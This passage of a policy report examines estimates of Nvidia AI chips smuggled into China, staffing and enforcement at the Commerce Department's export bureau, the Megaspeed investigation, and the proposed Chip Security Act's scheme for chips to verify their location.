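Press reports therefore account for about 120,000 of the 282,000, or 43%, and nearly all of that is from Megaspeed. Some of the court figures are also less certain than they look. Epoch AI's chip counts for the Singapore case equal the dollar amounts divided by exactly $25,000, so they appear to be calculated from those amounts rather than counted directly.

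Epoch AI estimated a total from the list using a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random values for each unknown. Using the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, which gives about 106,000 H100-equivalents. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing chips reached China, which gives about 55,000. The smaller cases add 28,000, for a total of about 190,000. Epoch AI then assumes that about 80% of what has been alleged is accurate, which leaves about 150,000.

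In the last step, which matters most, Epoch AI assumes that the public has learned of only about a quarter of all diversion, so it divides by 0.25. That gives about 600,000, close to the 530,000 that its simulation produced for this half of the work. By this calculation, three-quarters of the diverted chips belong to unreported schemes, a larger share than the simple 55% suggests.

Nobody has measured that detection rate. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper end at 60%. With 150,000 as the starting point, a rate of 10% would mean 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents, and a rate of 80% would mean fewer than 200,000.

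A single rate also works badly when two cases make up almost 90% of the list. If prosecutors had never discovered the Super Micro scheme, the same calculation would have given about 270,000, although just as many chips would have reached China. Discovering one more scheme of that size would add hundreds of thousands to the estimate.

Epoch AI checked the result by estimating sales inside China. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. Sales per seller are much less certain, and Epoch AI's range for most of the period is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate from this method is 700,000 chips.

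The two results agree fairly well even though their biggest unknowns differ, which supports the estimate. But they are not independent, because three brokers whom journalists interviewed appear in both sets of cases, and the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in sales during 2025 may include some of the same servers as the Super Micro indictment. Epoch AI acknowledges the overlap but averages the two simulations, which narrows the final range more than the overlapping evidence justifies.

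Two earlier estimates were also close. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated a total of about 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI used the think tank's method for its own sales estimate. Because all three estimates draw on the same work, their agreement is weaker support than it first appears.

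Epoch AI's estimate can't independently confirm the reporting by Bloomberg, the Financial Times and others that it draws on. It also couldn't confirm a story about a single laboratory, because the 2,500 or so Blackwells that DeepSeek may have used would be less than 1% of the estimate's median.

Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while its estimate of their computing power tripled. Computing power grew faster mostly because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, for which it has evidence from the indictment and the Chinese market. These figures cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia or that its subsidiary bought there.

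## Can the Commerce Department enforce the rules, and could chips report their location?

In early 2025, Alper and Freifeld reported, citing three unnamed people, that the Trump administration had asked Matthew Borman to resign. Borman was the most senior career official in the part of BIS that writes the export rules and issues licences, and he had worked on the chip controls under both Trump and Biden. A longer version, Reuters' *Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say*, added that Eileen Albanese, who had long run the office that licenses semiconductor exports, had also left. Two of the sources said the administration had forced her out.

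On 3 March, Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) also listed both officials as having left or being about to leave. This confirms the departures but not the reason for them, since the publication said it was unclear whether BIS had fired anyone. *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026), which Alper did not co-write, covered the departure of another senior official, Elizabeth Cannon, in January 2026. Cannon ran an office that keeps risky foreign technology out of American supply chains, so her exit has little to do with chip smuggling.

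Freifeld and Alper's 2022 story about the "unverified" list, carried by iTnews, showed that some of the agency's difficulties have nothing to do with staffing. American officials can carry out an end-use check before BIS grants a licence or after the goods have shipped, but they have no police powers abroad and need the cooperation of the company and usually of its government. Even a successful check confirms only where the servers were that day.

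### Licensing staff and investigators

BIS had 403 funded posts in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its budget roughly doubled over the same period, to about $190 million. But 104 of the 182 new posts went to Cannon's supply-chain office. The number of posts for writing rules and processing licences rose from 217 to 218, during a decade when the United States imposed the chip controls and sweeping restrictions on Russia. Enforcement, which includes the special agents who investigate smuggling, grew from 171 posts to 247.

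GAO also found that BIS had no long-term staffing plan. The bureau had last made one in 2016 and stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. It could not tell the auditors what had happened to the plan because the employees involved had left.

The department then began losing staff. A Bloomberg News investigation from spring 2026, reprinted by TTNews as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, found that nearly a fifth of the 218 rulemaking and licensing staff had left. Ten of the 12 most senior jobs in that unit had changed hands since the start of 2025. An office that worked with allies on export controls was empty, which is a problem because most of the known smuggling routes run through friendly countries.

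BIS's total headcount had fallen by 101 people, or 19%, since 2024. The licensing unit and the supply-chain office reportedly lost about 40 people each, which would account for roughly 80 of the 101 if BIS had replaced none of them. The rest of the agency, which is mostly enforcement, must therefore have shrunk by about 20 or more. This is a rough calculation from separate counts, but it suggests that the investigators lost far fewer people than the licensing staff did.

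A staff shortage in the licensing office mostly hurts honest exporters, because smugglers don't apply for licences. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group, calculated that its members' licences for exports to allied countries took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The average for all licences in fiscal 2023 was 38 days. BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025, although a person familiar with the agency attributed part of the drop to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15% fall in applications.

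Licensing staff will have more to do with smuggling because the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and someone has to judge whether each buyer is real. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg. Other agencies told GAO that BIS had sometimes, without consulting them, removed licence conditions they had agreed on. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

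Congress raised the agency's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, which would bring it to about $235 million if the 2025 budget was close to 2024's. Most of the increase is for hundreds of new enforcement posts, which would nearly double the agency's enforcement staff. Hiring will take longer, and the goal in the spring was to add 100 staff by July.

David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House committee on 24 February 2026 that the US was stepping up its efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In November the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump. They also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties over the Biden administration.

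The 17 defendants are better evidence than the penalties. The departments gave no dollar amounts or dates for the penalties, which cover every kind of export case. One or two large settlements can also make up most of such a total. Neither number shows what share of the smuggling BIS catches. The number of people charged could rise because BIS has become better at finding smugglers or because there are more smugglers.

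Tips could help BIS, a small agency. A tip started the Singapore fraud case, and in May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower incentive programme at BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Warner's office.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, which accounts for about 40% of Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, is the largest public test of how BIS handles a suspect. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over about two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

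BIS started well. According to the joint statement from the Justice and Commerce Departments, it opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The departments did not disclose whether the agents found all the chips they were looking for.

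The next part is disputed. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case, according to a New York Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep strictly following the rules in the case, according to a Commerce official. Some officials nevertheless thought the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work.

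The reported facts don't establish that Nvidia got the inquiry stopped, though the headline implies it. Only the Justice Department can bring federal criminal charges, so it would normally take over a case that looked criminal, and a parallel inquiry at Commerce could interfere with its investigation. In their joint statement, the departments wrote that Justice took the lead after the June check, and they didn't mention the emails. They also promised to correct "inaccurate information" in the press but didn't identify any. Both accounts could be true, and the date and wording of Justice's request would show how much the emails had to do with it.

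On 19 November, two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking whether the department had let Nvidia "interfere with enforcement activity", and requested records of that kind by 1 December. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), a Reuters story, includes the replies. BIS said it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book". Nvidia said it consults department officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, as an American company does. Megaspeed said it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls, and it has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips.

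No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Six days later, the American departments still referred to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Singapore's police had been investigating false declarations about servers since February 2025. A year later, they concluded that they had insufficient evidence of an offence by Alice Huang, but they warned her for giving them inaccurate information about her role at the company and barred her from returning.

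BIS finally acted in public on 23 November, when it added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Revell (2026) covered the decision the same day in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything the export rules cover, and BIS will refuse applications by default. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, but it did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out.

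Because BIS could have listed Megaspeed on suspicion alone, its 17-month wait after the end-use check is harder to explain. It may have held back to protect the criminal case, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. But Nvidia's decision did not bind other suppliers. A listing also does not help locate the chips Megaspeed already has.

### How a chip could prove where it is

BIS has little information about chips after they leave the United States. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting," Tim Fist, a former engineer at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in May 2025. Location verification would give it a list to start from. The version that lawmakers discuss most works like this:

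1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into each chip and records a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key and measures how long the exchange took.

The signature shows which chip replied. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one. The round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so the maximum distance in kilometres is 200,000 × time in seconds ÷ 2. A round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

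If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply over fibre in less than 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore show that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A smuggler couldn't get around this with radio links, because even at the full speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, a signal can travel at most 1,500 kilometres and back in 10 milliseconds.

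The same reply doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, because Johor, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are all within 1,000 kilometres. Fist expected this kind of tracking to give a general, country-level location, but around Singapore even that would require quicker replies or more servers.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. Cables take detours, networks get congested, and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so a chip in Johor might sometimes take 40 milliseconds. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result. A chip that never replies quickly, or never replies at all, may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. Someone would have to go and look, so location verification would make investigators more efficient but wouldn't replace them.

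The method also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted it could put it in a cheap device near the Singapore server, and the device would respond in place of a chip that was in Shenzhen. This is a serious worry because the smuggler has the hardware and plenty of time.

Even a perfect location test can't identify the chip's user. If a laboratory in Beijing rents a server in Johor, the signature is valid and the reply is fast, as they would be for a Malaysian hospital. The same is true if a Chinese company's subsidiary owns the server. In DeepSeek's case, location verification could in principle have shown whether its Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia or abroad, but not that DeepSeek was the customer.

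### The Chip Security Act

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* made the plan for a law public on 5 May 2025. The copy on Representative Bill Foster's website has a San Francisco dateline and no byline, so there is no reason to credit it to Alper. Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, wanted the Commerce Department to write two sets of rules within six months. One would require chips to verify their location. The other would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which he accepted was technically harder.

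Foster said that much of the location technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Two sources told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips. That shows the method can work at scale, but Google owns both the chips and the data centres, so it has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

Ten days later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House with Foster as a co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a similar bill the week before, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), which reported both bills. The House bill did not advance until after the Super Micro indictment, which gave it "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March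 2026, according to the legislative record in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The bill is weaker than its reputation as a chip-tracking law suggests. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including pings from a trusted server, periodic audits at the data centre, and certifications from American companies that control their own chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) found that the version the committee passed in March still treated pings as optional and gave the department a year to impose a requirement.

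Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a data centre could hide problems before the auditors arrived. This criticism is sound, because an operator with missing chips could borrow others for the day unless the inspectors checked each chip's identity.

Supporters have tried to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July 2026 it was due to go into a package of amendments to the Senate version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In mid-November negotiators were still considering whether to include the Act, and Rehman expected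 the final text in December.

### Nvidia's software and the objections

Nvidia had long said publicly that it could not track its chips after selling them. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the software could prevent smuggling. Because the software is a tool for customers, it is unlikely to catch those who are smuggling, who have good reason not to use it.

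Nvidia may have gone further in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives had reacted to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

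This disagreement could affect what the law requires, because the committee's text calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. The Commerce Department could settle for audits and paperwork if it accepts the association's view, but it would have much less reason to leave out pings if it accepts what Foster says he heard.

Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls this a catch-22, since nobody can validate a system globally without first deploying it. It also says working prototypes already run on H100s. The associations are asking for too much, but the prototypes aren't enough evidence either, because a system that works for a cooperative owner may fail against one who is trying to steal the key. Both sides would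 learn more from a trial on a few thousand exported chips, with people paid to attack the system.

The security objection is that any function that responds to an outside server gives hackers another way in, and that foreign customers may fear a hidden off switch. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a think-tank analysis of the draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ensure that the mechanisms introduced no exploitable weaknesses. The draft also prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left harsher measures to a later study. These safeguards are reasonable in principle, though no department can guarantee that software has no flaws. Foster may revive the fear of an off switch with the stricter bill he intends to introduce in 2027, because it would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect.

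The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that pings would not enable government surveillance. The exchange needs only a random number, a signature and a time, so it cannot reveal what the chip is computing. But whoever runs the servers would learn roughly how many chips a company has and where they are. Competitors would pay for that information, so it matters whether the government, the manufacturer or a third party holds the records.

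On cost, the fund says chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so adding location would take little technical change. That addresses only the software. It would cost more to run trusted servers around the world and send people to look for chips that don't respond, and BIS would have to do much of the searching. The fund also expects location checks to make up for their cost by increasing exports, because BIS could approve more sales if it could detect when the chips moved.
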